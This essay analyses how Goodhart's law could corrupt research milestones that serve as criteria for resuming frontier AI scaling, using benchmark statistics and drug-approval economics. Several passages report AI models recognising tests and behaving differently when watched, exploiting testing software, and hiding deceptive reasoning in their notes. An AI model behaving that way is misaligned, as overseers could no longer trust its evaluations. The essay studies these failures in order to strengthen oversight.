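# Goodhart pressure on research milestones used as criteria for resuming AI scaling

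## What would have to be shown before scaling resumes, and who gains when it is?

AI companies make their models more capable mainly by scaling, which here means training them with more computing power, more data or better methods. A halt stops some or all of this training at the frontier of the field. One company might halt on its own, several might agree to, or a law might compel them. The best-known call for a halt, an open letter the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, was for at least six months. Later proposals mostly set a condition instead of a length of time. Such a condition is a resumption criterion, which somebody must judge to be met before scaling restarts.

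The condition for resuming scaling is often a scientific result, such as a reliable test for deception in AI models or a training method that keeps a model within its instructions. A result used this way is a research milestone. It is a proxy, something people can measure that stands in for something they cannot measure directly. Governments and the public want to know whether the next, more powerful model will be safe, but they can only observe how existing models do on existing tests. This gap matters more because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, would have billions of dollars at stake in the answer.

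Proposals differ a good deal in what they would stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations and restrict research into better algorithms. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that much computation to train. The campaign group PauseAI would stop only the largest general models, and one of its three tests for these is whether developers expect a model to surpass GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. By late 2026 much of the debate had moved from pausing to "pacing". *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) defines a pause as halting progress and later resuming it, and pacing as choosing how fast it goes. The distinction matters less here because pacing also needs a rule for when the next model may go ahead,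 and somebody to apply it.

### Four kinds of criterion

Besides the research milestone, there are three kinds of criterion for resuming scaling. A developer can submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and a judge accepts or rejects it. A fixed waiting period ends on a set date, regardless of what anyone has found by then. A government or a public can also decide that it is time to resume. Most proposals combine these criteria.

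*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how work would restart in more detail than most proposals do. In its scheme, developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at designing biological weapons. A developer whose model fails stops work on that model and similar ones, and other developers stop too when they hear of it. The first developer then investigates and adds safeguards, and everyone resumes once the model reaches a "safety threshold". Alaga and Schuett suggest setting this threshold higher than the one that triggered the pause, so that the model would have to pass harder and more varied tests than those it failed. They do not say how much higher, and they expect that whoever decides will need discretion.

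Alaga and Schuett describe four options for who decides when developers can resume. If pausing is voluntary, each developer decides for itself. If developers have signed a contract with one another, they decide jointly, perhaps by a vote, which may raise antitrust problems. In the third option, all developers hire the same auditor and restart only with its permission. In the fourth, a regulator decides based on an auditor's recommendation. Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least because, without an independent tester, developers can run the tests in a way that keeps their models below the danger threshold, whether they mean to or not.

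Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a much longer halt, potentially of decades. The halt targets superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They list conditions that might justify lifting the restrictions: a strong field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a years-long record of solving problems, an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single development project under global monitoring. World leaders might add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement and so presumably decide whether to lift the restrictions. Scher and colleagues call the details "open to debate".

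PauseAI asks for a pause of no fixed length. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, it says development should resume when building "provably safe AI" becomes possible. The same page also gives the condition as a broad technical and democratic consensus that developers know how to build frontier AI safely. These conditions differ, because people can agree without a proof. PauseAI does not say which would govern or who would certify it, and this matters because the group relies on the condition to answer its critics. Critics object that a pause lets less careful companies catch up, and that faster chips pile up in the meantime and allow a sudden jump in capability afterwards. PauseAI replies to both, in part, that nobody would restart before knowing how to build safe AI, but this reply works only if the judgement is honest.

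The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 also names nobody to measure whether its conditions have been met. Its signatories, who number in the tens of thousands according to Scher and colleagues, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work can be done safely and under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". The first condition is a loose research milestone, and the second is political.

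Plan A, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario of what its authors would like governments to do up to 2040. New training runs stop while the United States and China negotiate, and start again under a joint regime, so the first restart is purely political. The later steps are closer to a series of milestones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes the two governments raising a shared limit on capability in step, then stopping again in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as able as the best human minds. They spend roughly ten years using those systems to solve alignment. People give the systems final control over such things as nuclear weapons only once they are "very certain" that the systems are fully aligned, and the standard for superintelligence is higher still. Much of the evidence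 would come from AI systems whose own alignment is in question. The planners recognise this problem, and rely at first on keeping the systems confined to guarded data centres.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a general halt. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) instead outlines a law with five elements, much of which Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. The government could block a release, or even internal training, that posed an unacceptable risk. A significantly more capable model could not be used to improve its successors for perhaps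 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen that period. Finally, the authorities would hold back models that reached certain capability levels without matching gains in safety and security, which amounts to a resumption criterion even without a general pause.

| Proposal | Kind of criterion | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett | Safety case built mainly on tests | Each developer, developers jointly, an auditor or a regulator, depending on the version |
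| Scher and colleagues | Research milestones, then a political decision | Executive Council, at first the US and China |
| PauseAI | Research milestone with democratic consensus | Nobody named |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus with public support | Nobody named |
| Plan A | Political decision first, research milestones later | The US and Chinese governments |
| Amodei | Safety case and waiting period | A government agency, with outside testers |

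The proposals that require the most certainty before scaling resumes tend to be the vaguest about who decides whether that standard has been met. The more practical proposals name the judges, but some are companies that would profit from a decision to resume.

### What a restart is worth

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and so had to publish its accounts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September, or about $184 million a day, against $1.4 billion for the same quarter a year earlier. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it rented extra computing power at short notice. It has also committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, over roughly two decades, according to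 Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The payments will surely be uneven, but spread equally over twenty years they would come to some $45 billion a year, about two thirds of the company's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

These figures overstate the cost of a halt. Scher and colleagues, for instance, would let people keep using today's models, and a company could move some of its contracted computing power from training to serving customers. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could probably survive a stop of a few months. The larger loss would be in growth. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second quarter and the third, and new models presumably account for a fair part of that, though how much is hard to say. The company would also lose ground to any rival that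 did not stop. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect it from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called even this delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett wrote that a developer might lose "millions or even billions of dollars" in revenue by pausing, and for the largest companies billions now looks more realistic.

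Developers' suppliers and shareholders, and governments, may also gain when scaling resumes. Anthropic's commitments include about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud services, so Google has a stake in Anthropic's growth, as do the new shareholders. Plan A warns that if the halt drags on, a treaty might collapse or a hidden project might reach dangerous AI first. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of abandoning the agreement. An official who faced that choice while judging the milestone could want to hear that it had been reached, even if nobody had bribed or lobbied them.

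Companies in the industry also want different things. Alaga and Schuett point out that a leading company might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold its competitors back, and that a lagging company might want one to catch up. People can also honestly want an early restart, because if the next model is safe, every month of delay deprives users of its benefits, possibly including medical treatments. But the same people would want to restart if the model were unsafe and they had persuaded themselves it was safe.

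### How money bends a milestone

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, described the general problem in his 1975 paper *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*. Economists had found a fairly steady statistical relation between the money supply, incomes and interest rates, and policymakers hoped to use it to guide policy. The relation broke down in the early 1970s as they came to rely on it. Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities put pressure on it for purposes of control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later, blunter wording, which Alaga and Schuett also quote: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That is probably too strong, since some measures still work well enough after they become targets. The milder form used here is that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure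 once people are rewarded for its level, which can happen in several distinct ways.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar view in the 1970s while studying how to evaluate social programmes. Campbell argued that the more officials use a number to make decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. School tests, for example, may be a good measure of what pupils know under ordinary teaching, but a much worse one once teachers teach to the test. Campbell's version fits research milestones better than Goodhart's because he expected damage to the activity as well as to the measure. AI safety research itself may change if billions depend on what it finds.

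Suppose scaling is allowed to resume once researchers have "a reliable test for deception in frontier models". The companies waiting for this result could speed it up in three ways.

- **Early declaration.** A developer announces the milestone when a test has worked in one laboratory, on models weaker than those it plans to train next, and before any outside team has repeated the work. Nobody has to invent data. The argument is over the word "reliable", and the developer makes its case first and loudest. Criteria such as "broad consensus" or a "strong" research field are especially open to this, since an interested party can start to argue that they have been met after the first good year.
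- **A narrowed test.** Here the evidence is sound but the question has shrunk. Deception comes to mean false statements in short conversations, say, and leaves out quiet sabotage during weeks of programming work. Alaga and Schuett describe a neighbouring trick, in which developers train their models to pass the evaluations even though the models are dangerous. Either way the likely result is a false pass, one that wrongly declares an unsafe model or an ineffective safety method acceptable.
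- **Selective funding.** A company or its backers give money to the groups whose methods look likely to deliver the milestone and let the sceptics' grants lapse. Every individual study may be honest. After some years, though, the literature holds many favourable results and few serious attempts to break the method, and a judge who reads it fairly will find a consensus there. It need not be expensive. At Anthropic's present rate of revenue, $50 million in research grants equals about six and a half hours of sales.

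A company has less room to game a waiting period than a research milestone, though it can still try to influence the definition of the model that starts the period. A political decision to resume scaling is open to ordinary lobbying, which needs no scientific justification.

In an online forum discussion of how an AI company should behave during a pause, one commenter predicted that the government that imposed the pause would lack a lot of information, and that companies would by default try to mislead it, either to get the pause lifted or to gain an edge on competitors. The commenter gave no evidence, but the mechanism is plausible because a company would usually know more about its models than the officials judging it.

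Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, reaches a similar forecast without assuming that anyone lies. Westover criticises a popular scheme in which a company must halt development unless it can persuade outside auditors that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so the auditors would have to rely on loose judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects this to lead to "safetywashing", in which unsafe work is made to look safe, or regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, with companies carrying on as before but with the auditors' approval.

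Alaga and Schuett think the same pressure can do some good. Pauses are costly, and the most straightforward way for developers to avoid them is to make sure their models pass the evaluations, which gives them a reason to invest in safety research. This holds only when making a model safe is the cheapest way to get it to pass. Lawsuits could reduce the saving from a cheaper way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that compliance with an AI law should not shield a company from liability, in which case a developer that restarted after a false pass could still have to pay for the harm. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that liability is enough on its own. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, and the disasters that lead people to propose a halt could cost far more than that.

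## How can an alignment milestone be reached without the safety it stands for?

Companies waiting to resume scaling have reasons to game a milestone, but a milestone can also fail when everyone involved is honest. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such failures by cause, using the example of a regulator who accepts whatever scores above a threshold on a proxy for the regulator's goal. In a regressional failure, high scores are partly luck. An extremal failure happens when the relation between proxy and goal breaks down at unusual values. A causal failure happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal, and an adversarial failure happens when someone with other aims exploits the proxy. Several of these can affect the same milestone, and a precaution against one may not prevent the others.

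### The best of a hundred methods

Suppose scaling may resume once somebody finds a training method that makes models honest, and a hundred research groups each submit a candidate. Each method's score on a standard test is its true value plus an error. True values and errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, so the top score averages about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5. Because true values and errors vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any score, so the winning method's true value averages only about 1.8.

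Suppose also that a safe restart needs a true value of at least 3. The top score would exceed 3 in about 82 of every 100 such contests, but the winning method's true value would be at least 3 in only about six. A judge who took the scores at face value would therefore mostly pass methods that fall short, even though nobody had cheated.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional kind of failure as the easiest to beat, because a judge can use Bayes' rule to discount each score for the luck it probably contains. In this example the judge would halve each score, however many groups compete. To set the discount, the judge has to know how much of the spread in scores is error, which means checking some scores against a more trustworthy measure. Nobody has such a measure yet for honesty in AI models. Choosing the top scorer still helps, since a method picked at random would have a true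 value of 0 on average. With 10,000 methods instead of 100, the top score would average about 5.4 and that method's true value about 2.7, so a bigger contest still produces a better method, though it widens the gap between score and true value.

AI companies have been able to benefit from this kind of luck on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors to the site put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models, and found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models.

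To measure the advantage of reporting only the better score, the researchers submitted two copies of one model without telling the site that they were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error on each score was about 20 points, so the difference was noise, but a company that could hide the lower score would have gained four places. The researchers then submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests, and these scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had an interest in criticizing it, though the result with identical copies hardly depends on who ran the test. A developer could benefit in the same way from repeated attempts at a safety test if it could choose which attempt to report.

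### When large errors are not rare

When a test's errors follow a bell curve, very large errors almost never happen. Some tests, however, work well nearly all the time and occasionally fail completely. Their errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are uncommon but much more common than a bell curve would predict. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that this can completely change the outcome of selection. If errors have heavy tails and true values do not, an extremely high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from an exceptionally good method, so beyond some point, selecting for higher scores means selecting for larger errors.

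In one of their examples, true values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The errors have heavy tails, but their standard deviation is 256 times smaller than that of the true values, so score and true value agree almost perfectly over the whole population. As the regulator raises the threshold, the average true value of the methods above it first rises, then drops sharply, and at the highest thresholds returns to 0.5, the average expected from picking at random.

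Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, name the possible outcomes by what happens to the average true value as the threshold keeps rising:

- **Benign.** The average true value keeps rising towards its maximum, even though, among the top scorers, the score gradually stops indicating which method is better. The best-of-100 example belongs here.
- **Weak.** The average true value stays below some ceiling, short of the best possible, however high the threshold goes.
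- **Strong.** The average true value falls towards its minimum, so further selection does harm.

(El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "weak" and "strong" a little differently, for a correlation among the top scorers that is near zero or negative.)

Suppose that a test's scores have a correlation of 0.99 with true safety, which would be extraordinarily good, since 1 means perfect agreement. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough formulas, if the test's errors are heavy-tailed, it could be unwise to select more narrowly than the top 14% of methods. With bell-curve errors and the same correlation, the score would remain informative down to about the best one in 50 billion. Correlation alone is therefore a poor guide to how strongly people can optimize for a measure before it stops being useful.

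These calculations assume that errors are independent of true values. That is probably false for deception, because a skilled deceiver would look more honest than a clumsy one, so the most dangerous models might get the errors that raise their scores most. Majka and El-Mhamdi found that, in an example where low true values go with large errors, the average true value fell towards zero, the lowest possible, as the threshold rose. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed another example in which it falls without limit. Both examples prove that such a collapse is possible, but nobody has shown that any safety test in use behaves this way.

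A simple flaw in scoring can make a safety benchmark badly misleading. In the benchmark R-Judge, a model reads records of AI agents' actions and decides whether each record is unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculates the score of a program that answers "unsafe" every time. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, the program catches all of them, and 52.7% of its alarms are correct. The benchmark's headline score combines these two figures into 0.690 out of 1, which beats five of the 21 real models tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The model that was best at recognising harmless records got 97% of them right but scored only 0.702. People searching widely for methods that score well would eventually find a shortcut like this, whether or not they meant to.

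Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can predict where a proxy will break, because that would require a mathematical description of the true goal. They conclude that developers need a fixed limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI systems. They seem right about the breaking point, but their view that the strong case is a plausible default is harder to accept, because the theorems cover only a few families of distributions and nobody knows which of them a real safety test resembles. A judge could also look for early signs of trouble, for instance by comparing the official score with measures that nobody is rewarded for improving.

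### Outside the range where the test worked

Heavy tails can make a proxy fail even if its relation to the goal is the same everywhere, but in an extremal failure that relation changes. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this happens. Researchers may have fitted too simple a rule to a limited range of cases, so that it fails outside that range. Or the world may work differently past some point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed to measure.

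A test for deception could fail in either way. Researchers would develop it on models that lie clumsily, contradicting themselves or showing some telltale pattern in their internal workings, and it might catch all of them. A more capable model could pass by lying consistently and without the pattern. Resumption criteria are especially prone to this because they are meant to justify training models more capable than any researchers have been able to test. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure, since behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. There are already hints that the relation between capability and safety shifts. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and reports preliminary evidence from several that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more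 on their own.

More data from today's models would not solve this problem. Raising capability in small steps and rechecking the test after each one might help. The two governments in Plan A raise their capability limit gradually in much the same way. This would work if tests become less reliable gradually, but much less well if a model becomes able to defeat a test within a single step.

### Raising the score without raising safety

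*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a simple example of causal failure. A chatbot's longer answers tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long, but a developer who rewards length gets longer answers that are no more informative. An alignment milestone could fail in the same way if it relied on the notes that models write while working through a problem. Suppose honest models rarely write about misleading the user in these notes. A developer could train a model until such passages disappeared, and its notes would then look like an honest model's even if it went on to mislead users.

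Singh and colleagues measured a similar effect for the Arena. They raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a test closely related to the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks.

For resumption criteria, the most important cause of high scores may be general capability, because scaling increases it directly. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how closely safety benchmarks track capability. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and reduced them to one capability score per model. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety benchmark, counting a higher score as safer.

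| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts; used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
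| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at only 0.675 on average, so by this standard TruthfulQA was as much a test of capability as they were. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability or training compute. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety, which is narrower than Westover's use of the word. The negative figures show that safety can get worse as models improve. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that people may judge OpenAI's GPT-5 less safe than its far weaker GPT-2, because only GPT-5 could help design weapons.

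The models in the 2024 study are long out of date, and later research complicates its findings. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that capability and safety are only partly correlated. It also reports that safety training reduced models' vulnerability considerably more than general scaling would predict. This is good evidence against the most pessimistic view, that safety scores measure only capability. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation can depend on how a test is scored. Models' scores on a general-knowledge test correlated at 0.71 with their accuracy on R-Judge when harmful and harmless records were weighted equally, but at only 0.16 with the share of harmless records they recognised.

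Researchers have since found that safety tests often rank the same models differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares rankings from 56 benchmarks. Capability tests with the same label produced consistently similar rankings, whereas safety tests labelled refusal, bias or safety detection often had correlations with one another near or below zero. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three benchmarks for AI agents and also got three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, did best at not carrying out harmful tasks, yet recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless. Neither paper concludes from these differences that the tests are badly made, since safety covers many different things. But a company that can propose the test for a milestone could choose the one that makes its own models look best.

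Wang and colleagues' results also show the risk of declaring results early. Two of the benchmarks appeared to trade off against each other when the sample was seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but the correlation disappeared with 18 models (+0.02).

A milestone that tracks capability would be a strange condition for ending a halt, because the next, larger model would probably meet it without any new safety work. Companies could even argue that they needed to resume scaling to meet it. A test that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since larger models may really be more truthful. But passing it would be little evidence that researchers had solved the problem that led to the halt.

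### Working to the test, and working against it

Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial kind of failure covers anybody whose aims differ from the regulator's. They mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this category is too broad to be very useful. The objection is fair for milestones, because the category would include both a company that drops the hard questions from a test and an AI model that behaves well only when watched, and a rule against one would not stop the other.

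Companies can also make a milestone unreliable without meaning to deceive anybody. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved that when workers have several tasks and their pay depends on measured performance, they shift effort from the tasks that are hard to measure to the ones that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this result to AI systems, which have limited resources to spread over many aspects of quality and are rewarded for only some of them. The result applies just as well to a company's safety staff.

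Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and two equally important jobs: making models honest in short conversations, which the milestone's test covers, and preventing sabotage during long tasks, which it does not. Let progress on each job equal the square root of the number of people doing it, so that each extra person adds a little less. The best split is 50 and 50. Now suppose the prize for passing the test makes progress on honesty worth three times as much to the company as progress on preventing sabotage. The company then does best by dividing its staff in proportion to the squares of these values, with 90 people on honesty and 10 on sabotage. Progress on honesty rises from 7.1 to 9.5, about a third. Total progress falls from 14.1 to 12.6, about a tenth, so the models are less safe than they would have been without the prize, even though the company has made real progress on what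 the test measures.

This may be too gloomy, because work on one problem can help with another. A method that makes models honest in conversation might also make them less likely to sabotage long tasks. Wang and Huang accept that such spillovers would reduce the loss, but say they would remove it only if the measured and unmeasured qualities always moved together. Employers with this problem can sometimes weaken the reward for the measured task, but that is hard for whoever sets a resumption criterion, because most of the reward comes from customers and investors.

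Wang and Huang expect tests to cover a shrinking share of what matters as AI systems use more tools, such as web browsers, databases and payment systems. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that need a separate check. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and 100 tools make 4,950. If the testing budget grows only in proportion to the number of tools, it can't keep up with the number of pairs. How quickly coverage falls depends on the share of pairs that interact in ways that matter, which Wang and Huang assume is constant.

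Up to this point the test itself has stayed the same. Wang and Huang separate gaming a fixed test, which they call the Goodhart regime, from degrading the test, which they call the Campbell regime. An AI system might degrade a test by producing work so complicated that the evaluators can no longer assess it properly. The people in charge can add what a fixed test left out, but a test that is being degraded may get worse faster than they can improve it. Wang and Huang conjecture that AI systems will start to degrade tests once they pass some level of capability, but they offer only a partial argument for this. A company could degrade a test before then by letting test questions leak into its training data or by hiring away the people who design the tests.

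AI models can now also undermine a milestone themselves, by recognising or exploiting the test. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* were not expected to capture adversarial failure, because the models of 2022 were not powerful enough for adversarial strategies. In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported that frontier models can sometimes recognise a test, and may then behave differently than they would in ordinary use. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) mention cases in which frontier models exploited the testing software or visible test cases instead of completing the task. They warn that these examples do not show how common such behaviour is, and ask researchers who report that models recognise tests to state the exact conditions and the number of trials. Even a low rate would be serious for a milestone about deception, since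 a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would pass the test meant to catch it. Keeping the questions secret would not help much if the model could still recognise the setting.

### Which milestones are most exposed?

A pass mark on a fixed, public benchmark is probably the weakest possible milestone. Companies can train their models on similar material, and a larger model may pass even without that training. Luck also matters more as scores converge, and Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which the leading models' scores were close together on 29. Safety benchmark developers who took part in *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) often did not know whether or how anyone used their benchmarks, and some questioned whether safety benchmarks mean much at all. A government that adopted one of these tests as a resumption criterion might be using it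 for a purpose its designers never intended.

A model can especially easily pass tests of what it knows without being safe. In Ren and colleagues' results, recognising the moral answer correlated closely with capability, while measures of how models behave did not. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports that in several benchmarks, agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway. A test of behaviour, such as whether a model deceives its user when it could gain by doing so, is therefore better evidence. But this kind of test is also the most vulnerable to a model recognising that it is being tested, so "a reliable test for deception" would be among the riskier milestones even if the test were otherwise well designed.

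Resistance to live attack seems harder to game than a fixed test. Ren and colleagues found that scores on fixed sets of difficult examples tended to correlate with capability, while resistance to several attacks designed to break through a model's safeguards did not. New attackers can also look for weaknesses the developer has neglected, so the developer has less incentive to prepare for one known list of questions. But a failed attack is weak evidence of safety if the attackers lacked skill or time.

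PauseAI's condition of "provably safe AI" appears to escape most of these problems, because luck cannot make a false proof valid. Wang and Huang's argument does not apply when the evaluation covers every aspect of quality. They think such coverage is technically possible in formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program meets a specification, but unrealistic for general-purpose AI. Somebody would also have to define "safe". As with a narrowed test, if that definition left out some kinds of harm, developers could prove their models safe and still build dangerous ones.

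An imperfect measure can still be informative when the pressure on it is mild, which is a good reply to much of this pessimism. In the best-of-100 example, choosing the top scorer raised the average true value from 0 to 1.8. Even in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example where selection ends up useless, the early rounds improve the true value before later ones do damage. Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that benchmark scores "remain useful evidence" if people interpret them carefully. A safety score may work well when researchers use it only to compare their own methods.

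The pressure on a resumption criterion will probably be strong, given what a restart is worth, but the criterion's design can make some difference. A company gains nothing by scoring above a pass mark, unlike on a leaderboard, so a moderate mark limits how hard companies will search for flaws in the test. The higher mark that Alaga and Schuett want for restarting makes sense if the test's errors follow something like a bell curve, because a higher score then means a safer model on average. If the errors have heavy tails, a high enough mark could let through mainly models that benefit from some flaw in the test. Alaga and Schuett's proposal for more varied tests seems safer, and Majka and El-Mhamdi also suggest combining several proxies. A company would then need to find a flaw in most of the tests, or one trick that works on all of them, such as a model that can tell when it is being tested.

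## How strict must a test be when passing it is worth billions?

Any test will sometimes pass a safety method that does not work. Demanding more evidence makes these false passes rarer, and researchers in many fields accept a rate of 5%, largely by convention. Economists who study drug approval argue that the acceptable rate should depend on how much money is at stake. In drug approval, as with a research milestone, the party that runs the study profits from a pass.

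Suppose a developer has a safety method it knows is worthless. A study of the method costs $100 million, and a pass would let the developer resume scaling, which is worth $20 billion to it. If the false-pass rate is 5%, the study returns $1 billion on average, a net gain of $900 million. The developer loses money on average only if the false-pass rate is below the cost of the study divided by the value of a pass, which here is 0.5%.

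*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) showed that a regulator who commits to this deterrence condition in advance can screen out everyone who knows that their product is bad. The test then works mainly as a deterrent. In the ideal case nobody submits a worthless method, so every pass is genuine, even though the test would pass up to one in 200 worthless methods if people submitted them. An earlier draft, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014), explains that regulators need a deterrent because good ideas are limited but the supply of bad ones is almost unlimited. Anyone could propose thousands of useless school reforms, and a few would do well in a trial by luck. The same is surely true of alignment methods.

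Cheap tests have to be stricter, which is a problem for AI because running an alignment test may take little more than computing time and a few staff. If a test cost $1 million and the prize was still $20 billion, the false-pass rate would have to be below 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

### The same sums for drugs

Under Tetenov's condition, the usual 5% threshold is more than strict enough for the average drug, but not for the best-selling ones. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, puts the average cost of Phase III trials, the large final trials before approval, at $119.2 million. Tetenov uses $802 million, the average research spending per approved drug, as the profit from approval, because earlier work had found that profits and research spending were about equal. The trials therefore cost 14.9% of the profit, and the threshold can be no higher than that.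 The best-selling tenth of drugs had 5.5 times the average sales, which lowers the limit to 2.7%.

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, show that a test can become unreliable when the reward for passing it grows. In their example, a trial costs $10 million and passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it has no financial incentive to do so. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same trial earns the company $40 million on average. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be useless.

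They also calculated what a company could expect to earn by putting a placebo through three simplified versions of the approval process at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They assumed the trials cost $50 million in total.

| What the regulator requires | False-pass rate | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in both of two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
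| Success in one trial, at a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The loosest version is more lenient than the FDA usually is. The calculation also leaves out lawsuits, reputational damage and insurers who refuse to pay for a doubtful drug, all of which would make bluffing less attractive. Even so, the prize for restarting frontier training probably belongs towards the right of the table.

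Bates and colleagues also assume that companies know whether their drugs work, which they seldom do. A developer who is unsure about its method may take a test that it would skip if it knew the method didn't work. In the example of the $100 million study and the $20 billion prize, suppose that the false-pass rate is 0.5% and the test passes 80% of working methods. A developer who gives its method only a 1% chance of working would still have about a 1.3% chance of passing, for an expected prize of $259 million. If many developers took this gamble, about 38% of the passes would be false. The deterrence condition is therefore better treated as a minimum.

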